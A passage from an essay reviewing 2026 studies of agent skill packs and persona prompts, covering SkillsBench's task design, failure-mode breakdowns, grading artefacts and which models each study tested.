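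*SkillsBench Review*, in the newsletter evaluatingevals, argues mainly that the tasks in the benchmark's first version don't represent professional work. Contributors earned co-authorship of the paper, which appeals more to academics than to people working in healthcare or law. The gain of 51.9 points in healthcare, the largest in that version, came from only two tasks. Because software had to mark every answer right or wrong, the benchmark excluded tasks that call for judgment, such as assessing whether a contract clause is enforceable. The same rule would probably have excluded a recommendation on Marlow's loan, even though differences in criteria matter most in cases like this.

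The review also objects to how closely the skills matched the tasks, since contributors submitted the two together. One skill for analyzing hedge funds' holdings included an example that compared the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters as the task. In practice, an agent first has to find a suitable skill, which someone may have written for a related problem, so the review says the average gain may be an upper bound. In the later version, Li and colleagues say that contributors drew their skills from public sources or earlier experience.

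Results were much less favorable on SWE-Skills-Bench, which tests skills on software projects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, describe its gains as limited and note that some skills made results worse by conflicting with the project they were used on. The focus on software may explain part of the contrast with SkillsBench, since models already know a lot about programming and a skill has less to add. Software engineering had the smallest gain of any field in the first version of SkillsBench (4.5 points) and the second smallest in the later one (11.6).

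### Which behavior a skill changes

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected earlier attempts at command-line and SkillsBench tasks and turned them into skills. They then had agents try the same tasks across 528 sets of matched conditions. The success rate was 59.1% with no help, 55.9% with cleaned-up records of the earlier attempts, and 61.9% with the skill made from those records.

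The skills therefore added less than three points to the success rate without help. But the agents failed in quite different ways, according to the labels that a judge model assigned:

| Result | No help | With a skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded by a workable procedure | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| Failed in carrying out or checking the work | 37.3% | 23.5% |
| Misused or ignored guidance, or hit an outside limit | 3.6% | 14.8% |

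Part of the increase in the last row follows by definition, since an agent without a skill has little guidance to misuse. The fall in the middle row is more informative. The skills improved practical steps much more than the agents' solutions or testing. Failures in setting up the computing environment fell from 5.3% to 0.2%, while errors in the algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%, and failures from not running the work to check it fell from 12.5% to 11.7%.

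The judge also labeled how each skill affected the run. It labeled 65.7% of cases "procedural anchor", meaning that the skill supplied a usable procedure, order, checklist or plan for checking the work. Only 4.5% were labeled "knowledge injection", meaning that the skill supplied facts the agent lacked. These skills came from records of what agents had done, so it isn't surprising that they mainly supplied procedures. A skill that contains a bank's default rates might work differently. The study's human checks covered the success and failure labels, so the labels for how the skills worked are less certain.

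A small comparison on 26 tasks suggests that the specific procedure mattered. Agents passed 47.7% of runs with a short plan based on the task instructions, 59.2% with a template that told them to test first, and 79.2% with the skills.

Agents could also apply a skill too rigidly. In 10.0% of the runs with a skill, the main failure was that the agent ignored or misapplied the guidance, for example by keeping an assumption that no longer held. Li and colleagues found similar problems in tasks where skills lowered the pass rate. Some skills prescribed needlessly heavy procedures, some replaced a better approach the agent would otherwise have taken, and some relied on a tool the agent couldn't debug. A credit-officer pack could also lower performance if its cash-flow test led the model to miss something more important in the file.

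In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether agents completed a task and whether they did it the way a skill prescribes. They generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 published skills and tested 19 configurations, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. When Claude Opus 4.8 was given the skill, its score for completing the task rose from 93.3 to 97.5 out of 100, and its score for following the skill's preferences rose from 59.8 to 88.0.

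Scores for individual items give much more detail than a pass rate because they show which behavior changed. One task was to repair a script that used an outdated command for Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agent kept the old command, `huggingface-cli`, when it didn't have the skill, but with the skill it switched to the new one, `hf`, and checked the user's identity in the way the skill required. A tester could score each step of the credit officer's procedure the same way.

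However, the items came from the skills, so they measure the changes that the skills prescribe. A test of wider changes would need items that the skill's author hadn't thought of. In this example, the skill also supplied the name of the new command, so the change is partly due to added information. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison favors the runs with skills. They work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills.

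Cheng and colleagues tested how much a skill's effect depends on the agent. They ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in three harnesses, making nine configurations. On 32 of the tasks (36.78%), the same skills raised the pass rate in some configurations and lowered it in others. The traces suggest this happens partly because a recommended procedure can burden an agent that struggles to carry it out.

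Chance could produce many of these reversals, as in Zhang's example of a pack with no effect. With the same three runs per condition and a 50% pass rate, nine configurations would have about a 95% chance of showing at least one apparent gain and one apparent loss. Most real tasks are probably more stable, but the 36.78% still needs to be compared with the rate expected from chance alone.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept the skills for a task the same and changed only the instructions for combining them. In all three configurations tested, setting a goal for each stage, or listing which earlier results each step needs, worked better than giving only the order of the steps. This suggests that much of a procedure's value comes from explaining what each step is for. The extra benefit of listing the dependencies came mostly from the 11 tasks with five or six skills, so this part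 of the result is tentative.

### When accuracy and reasoning come apart

An agent's success rate can stay nearly the same even when the skills it uses change substantially. Jiang and colleagues gave agents collections of 5 to 100 skills that always included the right ones for the task. As the collections grew, the share of right skills among those the agents used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while the success rate rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%.

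For the same reason, the lack of improvement in Huang's data-science experiment doesn't show that the skills left the model's procedure unchanged. In most configurations of the smart-contract audits, agents' actions or text shifted in ways that a test of results alone could have missed.

An average can also hide helpful and harmful changes by combining them. The small overall gain in Jiang and colleagues' study includes results from skills made from successful attempts and skills made from failed ones. On one set of command-line tasks, the coding agent Codex passed 59.4% of runs without help, 75.5% with skills made only from successes, and 51.6% with skills made only from failures.

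Accuracy can also rise without better reasoning. The 44-point gain that Khan and colleagues report is for Gemma3-12b on a math test with five answer options. It scored 20.9% with a plain prompt, 23.2% when told to think step by step, and 67.3% with a role. Guessing would score about 20%, and the older and smaller Gemma2-9b scored 54.7% on the same test with a plain prompt. It's more likely that the grading software misread many of Gemma3-12b's answers than that the model couldn't do the math. The role prompt may have led to answers that the software could read.

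Results for unusual roles support this explanation. As a poet, Gemma2-9b scored 3.9% on the math test, far below the level of guessing. A model that reasoned badly but still picked an option should have done better, so most of its answers probably contained no option the software could read, which Khan and colleagues count as wrong. They interpret the drop as a sign that models struggle with irrelevant expertise, but a change in answer format could also explain it.

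Format may also have contributed to the gains in SkillsBench. In the first version, failures to meet a task's specifications fell sharply with skills, according to evaluatingevals. Some skills may have helped mainly by telling the agent what kind of file to produce. İşcan's small model gained as much from headings as from the full Popperian skill, so its improvement doesn't show that the skill gave it a new method of reasoning either.

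### Which models the studies tested

The studies differ widely in how current their models are:

| Study | Date in 2026 | Models tested | Main measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, first version | February | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and others | Accuracy |
| Li and colleagues, later version | Not stated | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and others | Accuracy |
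| Xiao and colleagues | May | GPT-4o mini | Quality |
| Shaposhnikov and colleagues | June | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and others | Task completion and prescribed behavior |
| Jiang and colleagues | August | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Accuracy and types of failure |
| Zhuang and colleagues | September | Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, up to 32 billion parameters | Accuracy |
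| Khan and colleagues | October | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and small open models | Accuracy |
| Cheng and colleagues | October | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-27B | Accuracy, with analysis of traces |
| *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* | November | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and others | Quality and instruction following |

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, although other studies may. Chettupalli and Dingari tested a more recent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, but it is the smallest in its family, and they measured pass rates.

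The persona results are the most dated. Xiao and colleagues used a small model from 2024, and Khan and colleagues deliberately left out models trained to reason at length before answering. A model that considers priorities and edge cases without being asked may gain less from being given a role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve, but that isn't good evidence of this, because the largest Qwen model started at almost the same score and still gained about one point.

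Claude Opus 4.8 could already complete nearly all of Shaposhnikov and colleagues' tasks without skills, so adding them could hardly raise its success rate, but they still changed how it did the work. As models improve, tests that record only whether a model succeeds will probably miss more of what a skill pack changes.
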